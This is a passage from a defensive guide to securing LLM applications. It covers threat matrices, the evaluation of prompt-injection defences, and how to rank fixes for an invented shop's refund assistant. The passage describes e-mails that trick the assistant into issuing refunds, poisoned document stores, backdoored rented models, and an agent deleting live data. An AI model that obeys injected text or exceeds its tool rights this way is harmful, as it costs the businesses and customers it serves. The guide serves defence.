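| The assistant takes no action at all | The attack failed, and so did the task |
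| The server returns error 429 or crashes | Inconclusive; repeat the request |

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) recommends the "inconclusive" verdict. In four of the paper's runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests, and a widely used benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. The paper also shows why the team needs to include ordinary tasks. A warning in the prompt stopped 110 attacks on one agent, but in 76 of those cases the agent made no tool call. On another agent, the same warning cut success at legitimate tasks from 50.5% to 17.0%.

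The team also has to define what "off" means for each control. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) studied a security gateway that forwards doubtful requests to a classifier. Across 25,000 prompts, switching the classifier off changed 674 decisions when the gateway treated the doubtful requests as allowed, 135 when it left them unresolved, and 12 when it used its own fallback rule. The classifier's apparent importance therefore depended on how the gateway handled those requests without it.

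A further suggested test keeps the classifier on but makes it always give the same verdict. Switching the verdict from "always malicious" to "always harmless" changed the gateway's decision on only 152 prompts, so even a perfect classifier in that position could not have changed more than 152 decisions. A team that finds a limit this low should change the rules around the classifier before paying for a better one.

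Small differences take more runs to confirm. Bounite and Iklassov found that changing the order in which an agent saw its tools could move attack success by up to 19 points. They suggest testing at least eight random orders when the expected effect is small, and using the same orders for the protected and unprotected versions. A few orders will be enough for the expenses team if the e-mail restriction cuts successful thefts from 30 to none, but a fall from five to three could easily be chance and would need the larger number.

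## Building the matrix and deciding what to fix first

Each row of the matrix comes from a documented case, such as EchoLeak for prompt injection or the malicious LiteLLM releases for supply-chain compromise. Times marked "Est." are estimates for a small team that controls the system in question. Only the zero-trust row includes a time from a real incident.

| Class | Entry point | Harm | Fastest mitigation | Time to deploy | Durable fix | Residual risk |
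|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Retrieval: an outsider's e-mail | Confidential data leaves | Block automatic loading of outside content | Hours (est.) | Keep the model that reads outside text away from tools | False text on screen; other ways out |
| Poisoning | Supply, or the document store | Wrong or hostile answers for months | Restrict who can write to the store | Hours (est.) | Quarantine new items and record their sources | Backdoors in a rented model |
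| Hallucination | Inside the model | Someone installs a malicious package | Check names against an approved list | Hours (est.) | Let code install only what passes the check | Claims that no record can confirm |
| Over-reliance | After display | False citations in a paid report | A named person opens every source | Same day (est.), then hours per report | Accept and pay for work only with signed checks | Careless or hurried reviewers |
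| Excessive agency | Tool | An agent deletes live data | Revoke write and delete rights | Minutes to hours (est.) | Separate test from production | Losses when a change goes live |
| Improper output handling | Display and tool | A program runs the model's text | Switch off the feature that runs it | Minutes (est.) | Encode output, or offer a fixed set of choices | False statements; lost features |
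| Denial of service | Input and retrieval | A large bill or an outage | Hard spending cap | Minutes if the supplier offers one (est.) | Token budgets per user and task | An outage when the money runs out |
| Supply-chain compromise | Supply | Stolen keys | Wait three days before taking new releases | Minutes per machine (est.) | Hash locks and an inventory | Malware that stays hidden longer |
| Zero-trust break | Between any two components | A thief copies customer records | Revoke tokens | Minutes with a list (est.); one day after confirmation in the Drift case | Authorise each action separately | Data already taken |

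### What the cases have in common

Eight of the nine fast mitigations are settings or short scripts, and the ninth is a rule for people. All nine leave the model unchanged, so it will still follow some malicious instructions and invent some package names, but fewer of these errors will cause damage. A team can change a browser policy or a database login in an afternoon, but it can't retrain a model it rents. These controls are also easy to test. For example, a team can attempt a deletion and check whether the database rejects it.

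In several durable fixes, the model proposes an action and ordinary code decides whether to carry it out. This check limits the harm from injected instructions, invented package names and requests that nobody should have authorised. A team that builds this check for one tool can often reuse much of it for the next.

Two of the problems, backdoors in rented models and over-reliance, have no quick technical fix. Restricting access to the document store does nothing about a backdoor, and changing supplier takes weeks without guaranteeing a clean model. A review rule for over-reliance can start the same day, but reviewers then spend hours on every report. A content block takes almost no work to run after the first afternoon.

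The times also depend on who controls the system. Copilot's customers could not have changed its link filter, and Lemkin could not have separated Replit's databases.

### A support assistant that issues refunds

Larkfield is an invented online shop that sells kitchen equipment. Each day, its assistant reads about 1,000 customer e-mails, searches a document store, replies in plain text and issues about 100 refunds of up to €200 each. Four people look after the assistant.

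They begin by listing the components and asking who can put text or requests into each one.

| Component | Who can supply text or requests | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | Anyone with an e-mail address | Input |
| Store of policies, manuals and past tickets | Twelve employees, and customers through their old e-mails | Retrieval |
| Model | Its supplier | Supply |
| Open-source packages | Their publishers | Supply |
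| Refund tool | Anyone who holds its permanent key | Tool |
| Outgoing e-mail | The assistant | Tool |

The list includes two surprises. Customers can write to the document store, because the company saves their old e-mails there, and the refund tool accepts its key from anywhere.

Software can draft such a list from an application's source code. Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) tested one such system in *THREATFOREST* on seven sample applications, and it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps for each. A panel of language models scored the threats, attack trees and mitigations between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1, but accepted only 29% of the system's matches between attack steps and catalogued techniques. Leo and colleagues say experts must review the output before production use. For Larkfield's six components, spending an hour drafting the list at a whiteboard is probably quicker.

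Moia and colleagues match threats to the kind of system they affect. The team does the same with the nine classes and drops the rows that don't apply to its assistant. It drops improper output handling because the assistant sends replies as plain text and the refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount. It also drops over-reliance because no employee acts on the assistant's answers. Customers do, but Larkfield can't make them check the answers, so it counts any resulting loss under hallucination. The refund tool also acts on the model's output, which the team records under excessive agency. The team writes down why it dropped each row, because a later change to the assistant could make the row relevant again.

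The team scores each of the seven remaining rows by multiplying how often the problem happens by what it costs. All the figures are invented.

| Row | How often | Cost each time | Loss per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: e-mails that trick the assistant into a refund | 3 a day | €100 | €300 | Guess from the few known cases |
| Excessive agency: the assistant's own wrong refunds | 4 a day | €45 | €180 | Check of 500 past refunds |
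| Hallucination: wrong answers about warranties and returns | 10 a day | €8 | €80 | Sample of replies |
| Zero-trust break: a stolen refund key | Once in 1,000 days | €80,000 | €80 | Guess |
| Supply-chain compromise | Once in 1,000 days | €60,000 | €60 | Guess |
| Poisoning through past tickets | Once in 250 days | €10,000 | €40 | Guess |
| Denial of service | Once in 100 days | €2,000 | €20 | Guess |

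The total is €760 a day. Only two of the seven figures come from Larkfield's own data, which will matter when the team tests its ranking.

### Loss removed per day of work

The team now needs a rule for what to do first. Doing the quickest fix first can cost more than starting with a slower one. Suppose fix A takes one day and stops a loss of €400 a day, while fix B takes five days and stops a loss of €3,000 a day. One person does both, and each loss continues until its fix is ready.

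| Order | Loss during the first fix | Loss during the second fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 × €3,400 = €3,400 | 5 × €3,000 = €15,000 | €18,400 |
| B, then A | 5 × €3,400 = €17,000 | 1 × €400 = €400 | €17,400 |

Starting with A delays B by one day, which costs €3,000. Starting with B delays A by five days, which costs €2,000. B should therefore go first, although it takes five times as long.

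The general rule is to divide the daily loss that a fix removes by the days of work it takes, then start with the highest result. Here A scores 400 and B scores 600. Scheduling theorists call this Smith's rule. It gives the lowest total loss because, whenever two neighbouring fixes are in the wrong order, swapping them reduces the loss without moving the others.

The rule rests on several assumptions:

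- One person or team does one job at a time. With two people, A and B can start together and the total falls to €15,400.
- Days of work are the same as days on the calendar. If a fix needs an hour's work and two weeks' approval, the team should request approval at once and do something else in the meantime.
- A fix has no effect until it is complete, each loss stays constant until then, and the savings from different fixes add up.
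- An average is a fair measure of the loss. A stolen key that costs €80,000 once in 1,000 days averages €80 a day, but a company that couldn't survive losing €80,000 should deal with it first whatever its score.

The third assumption is worth dropping where possible. Suppose the first two days of work on B would stop €2,000 of its €3,000 daily loss, and the other three days would stop the rest. The team can treat these as two jobs, with scores of 1,000 and 333, and do A in between. The total then falls from €17,400 to €11,200. This kind of saving is the main financial argument for putting a fast mitigation in place before starting the durable fix.

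A control's running cost also has to be subtracted from the loss it prevents. Larkfield could switch off automatic refunds in minutes, but handling 100 refunds a day by hand at ten minutes each would take almost 17 hours of staff time, or about €500 a day at €30 an hour. Wrong and fraudulent refunds together cost €480 a day, so manual handling would lose money even if staff caught every one. It would make sense as a temporary measure if fraud suddenly rose.

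### When one control covers several rows

Larkfield's team first picks one control for each row and applies the rule. The days of work are estimates.

| Control | Row | Days of work | Loss removed per day | Per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refund key only from the assistant's server | Zero-trust break | 0.5 | €60 | €120 |
| Wait three days before installing new packages | Supply-chain compromise | 0.5 | €40 | €80 |
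| Cap spending and limit each sender | Denial of service | 0.25 | €18 | €72 |
| Add an input filter | Prompt injection | 1 | €60 | €60 |
| Check each refund against the order | Excessive agency | 3 | €150 | €50 |
| Keep past tickets out of retrieval | Poisoning | 1 | €30 | €30 |
| Have code insert warranty and return periods | Hallucination | 4 | €60 | €15 |

The refund check, now in fifth place, is ordinary code that compares the order, the sender's address, the amount and the warehouse's record of the return, and passes anything doubtful to an employee. The team chose it to catch the assistant's own mistakes, but it works equally well when an e-mail has tricked the assistant. If it stops 90% of those fraudulent refunds, it removes another €270 a day. That raises its total to €420 a day, or €140 for each day of work, and moves it to first place.

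The check also makes the input filter less valuable. Only €30 of the daily loss from prompt injection would remain, mostly from replies that reveal other customers' orders. If the filter stops a fifth of that, it saves €6 a day, so it drops from fourth place to last.

All seven controls take 10¼ days. Over that time, Larkfield loses about €4,240 in the original order and €3,770 in the new one. The saving is only about 11% because the team does the same work either way. Most of the benefit comes from finding out that the filter can wait or perhaps isn't needed.

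If the refund check runs inside the assistant, it doesn't help against a stolen key, because a thief would send requests straight to the refund tool. Moving the check into the tool would cover the stolen-key row too. The team would then have to lower the saving from the address restriction, as it did for the filter.

### Doubling and halving the doubtful scores

Five of the seven losses are guesses. The team halves and doubles each guess in turn, keeping the other losses unchanged, and recalculates the order each time.

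| Control | Guess that changes | Halved | Original | Doubled | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund check | Prompt injection | €95 | €140 | €230 | 2nd, 1st, 1st |
| Address restriction | Zero-trust break | €60 | €120 | €240 | 4th, 2nd, 1st |
| Wait for packages | Supply-chain compromise | €40 | €80 | €160 | 4th, 3rd, 1st |
| Spending cap | Denial of service | €36 | €72 | €144 | 4th, 4th, 1st |
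| Past tickets | Poisoning | €15 | €30 | €60 | Joint 5th, 5th, 5th |

The order of the first four controls depends on guesses, but all four rank above the other three in every run, so the team can commit to them without further research. Their order hardly matters. Doing the three short jobs first would take a day and a quarter and cost only €171 more than starting with the refund check. Some teams would gladly pay that to have three controls finished by the second day.

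If every loss is wrong by the same factor, the order stays the same. It can change if the errors affect only some rows, as when a team exaggerates dramatic attacks and overlooks everyday mistakes. Changing one score at a time can also miss a change in order that happens only when two scores are wrong together. For example, removing past tickets would rank above the spending cap if the loss from denial of service were half the guess and the loss from poisoning were double.

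### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Many teams would skip the arithmetic and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or rating, such as green for low risk. A threat matrix doesn't need such a grid, but the grid is a common way to combine its likelihood and impact columns.

Tony Cox criticised the method in his 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* According to a summary by the risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018), Cox argued that a typical matrix can reliably compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give very different risks the same rating, or even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox also argued that ratings are a poor basis for dividing up a budget, and that two people can rate the same risk differently.

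Larkfield's seven rows can all come out as medium risk, although their daily losses range from €20 to €300. This happens if "low" likelihood means less than once a year and "high" means more than once a week, while "low" impact means less than €1,000 and "high" means more than €20,000. A fraudulent refund is then medium risk because it has high likelihood and low impact. A stolen key is also medium, with low likelihood and high impact, and denial of service is medium on both.

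The grid can also rank risks in the wrong order. A fault that occurs slightly more than once a week and costs €1,100 each time has high likelihood and medium impact, so most grids would rate it a high risk. But it costs about €160 a day, roughly half as much as the fraudulent refunds, which are rated medium.

Eight to Late (2009), a blog, works through Cox's proof and explains that the basic result assumes likelihood and impact are independent and evenly spread. Errors become more common if likely events tend to do little harm and unlikely ones a lot. Cox showed that a random ranking can then beat the matrix. Larkfield's risks follow this pattern, as do those of many LLM applications, which make small mistakes every day and suffer a serious theft once in several years.

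*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) agrees with Cox. An ordinal scale ranks values without measuring the distances between them, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying two such numbers, as many spreadsheets do, produces a figure with no clear meaning.

Julian Talbot, who defends the method, agrees that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings, but finds matrices very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and presenting them clearly. In a separate reply, Talbot objects that Cox's article used a badly defined table of consequences and lacked proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would help two people agree on a rating, but not solve Larkfield's problem, since its bands already have exact limits and still put everything in the middle.

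More bands reduce this compression, but a small difference can still change the rating at the edge of any band. JPT, an oil-industry magazine, describes a review of 30 papers that recommended risk matrices as good practice. It concludes that some of the flaws can be corrected while others seem harder to correct. Besides compression, it lists centring bias, people's tendency to avoid the highest and lowest scores.

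Cox's critics have one good argument against the alternative, which is that its numbers can be guesses. Larkfield's €80 for a stolen key is a guess, and writing it in euros doesn't make it better evidence than the word "medium". But the team can double or halve a number and divide it by days of work, and a colleague who disagrees can say which part of the estimate is wrong. A coloured grid is still reasonable for presenting the result to managers, provided the team has worked out the order of fixes separately.

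### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP has developed the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March 2026. The score comes from two formulas:

```
uplift = (10 - CVSS) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier
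AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The assessor scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1, including the agent's autonomy, the power of its tools, its long-term memory and whether it can change its own instructions. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong, tested mitigation.

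In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant so that it gives inaccurate results. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the ten factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5, which brings the total to 7.1 and moves the flaw from "low" to "high". When the uplift is much larger than the original score, OWASP sensibly advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw. Larkfield's refund check is an example of such a limit.

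AIVSS is less useful for deciding what to fix first. OWASP's ten worked examples score between 7.1 and 10, and seven of them are "critical". OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, so a team with those seven problems couldn't use the scores to rank them. OWASP also warns that the scores are ordinal and that averaging them is meaningless. Dividing them by days of work would be meaningless for the same reason.

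The mitigation factor also lets even the strongest control lower a score by only a third. A flaw scored at 9.9 falls to 6.6 whether the control stops 80% or 99% of the loss. OWASP explains that no control can fully remove the risk of unpredictable agents, but it calls the figure provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their results.

The formula also requires CVSS version 4.0 scores, since OWASP rules out scores from version 3.1. CVSS describes security flaws, so ordinary hallucinations fit it poorly. AIVSS works best for comparing two designs for the same agent, where the ten factors show which capabilities raise the risk.

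### SSVC's decision trees

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a few questions whose answers lead to a decision. Carnegie Mellon University created it in 2019 with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes the agency's own decision tree, which uses five factors: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, whether attackers can automate the attack, how widely essential services use the product, and the effect on public well-being.

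| CISA decision | What CISA recommends |
|---|---|
| Track | Fix within the usual update schedule |
| Track* | The same, but watch more closely for changes |
| Attend | Involve supervisors and fix sooner than usual |
| Act | Involve leadership and fix as soon as possible |

*SSVC.pm* (2026), a software developer's post, notes that CISA answers three of the decision tree's five questions for the flaws it assesses and leaves the other two to each organisation. That saves work, but the tree suits government bodies and critical infrastructure better than a kitchen shop. CISA refers organisations with a different mission to other trees.

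Larkfield would be better off with CERT/CC's tree for "deployers", organisations that install fixes on their own systems. CERT/CC is the university's centre for coordinating responses to vulnerabilities. Its *What is SSVC?* gives the tree's four priorities as defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. "Scheduled" means acting during normal working time, and "out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with extra resources if necessary.

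The priority depends on the answers to four questions. In an example from CERT/CC's *Using SSVC*, the priority is "scheduled" because a public demonstration of the attack exists, the affected system has controlled exposure, attackers cannot automate the attack, and the human impact is medium. According to CERT/CC's *Releases*, the 2023 version simplified the question about automation, which cut the decision tree from 108 combinations of answers to 72. Release 2025.9 added a standard format for complete decision tables.

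A team can change the priority attached to any combination of answers. CERT/CC treats these priorities as reflecting how much risk the team accepts, so two teams may give identical answers and reach different priorities. Each team sets its priorities before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to postpone the work.

SSVC suits the supply-chain row well, because the team can look up a published flaw in a package and answer the questions in minutes. It suits prompt injection and wrong refunds less well, because these are lasting weaknesses in Larkfield's own design and have no patch to schedule. Its decision tree also doesn't account for how long a fix takes. If three fixes are all "out-of-cycle", the team needs another way to order them.

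| Method | What the team enters | Result | Counts days of work | Good use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss removed per day of work | Frequency, cost and effort | An order of controls | Yes | Planning the next few weeks |
| Risk matrix | Bands of likelihood and impact | A colour or rating | No | Presenting results |
| AIVSS 0.8 | A CVSS 4.0 score and ten factors | A score up to 10 | No | Comparing agent designs |
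| SSVC | Answers to four or five questions | One of four priorities | No | Published flaws in installed software |

Larkfield could combine these methods by using the deployer tree to decide which published flaws need attention first, then ordering the remaining work by loss removed per day. OWASP is also drafting an SSVC method for agents and intends teams to use it alongside AIVSS.

### When to rescore the table

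OWASP recommends a new AIVSS assessment after a material change to the system or a significant change in the threats, and at regular intervals, such as every quarter. These are also good times to update a threat matrix. OWASP also recommends assessing components in combination, because two that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

| Change at Larkfield | What the team rescores |
|---|---|
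| A web chat displays formatted answers | Improper output handling returns to the table |
| Employees start to rely on the assistant's summaries | Over-reliance returns |
| The refund limit rises from €200 to €500 | Excessive agency, prompt injection and zero-trust breaks |
| The supplier replaces the model | Prompt injection and hallucination, after repeating the tests |
| Attackers hit another shop with a similar assistant | The likelihood of that kind of attack |
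| The team adds or removes a control | Every row that the control affects |

The last trigger is easy to forget. The refund check cut the value of the input filter from €60 a day to €6, and removing the check later would raise that value again. A supplier may also change a model without changing its name, so it is worth running a small set of test e-mails every month, even if nothing seems to have changed.

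New controls can also supply better figures. Once the refund check is running, its log will record how many refunds it stopped and how many of those came from suspicious e-mails. After a month, Larkfield can replace its guess of three fraudulent refunds a day with a measured rate. A rate of one a day would lower the saving from the refund check to €240 a day. The team will have built the check by then, so the new figure mainly affects whether the input filter is worth a day's work.

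Estimates for rare events will remain guesses for much longer, because a month without a stolen key is almost no evidence about a theft expected once in 1,000 days. For those rows, the team can record the date and reason for each guess, so that whoever reviews the table next quarter knows which figures to question.
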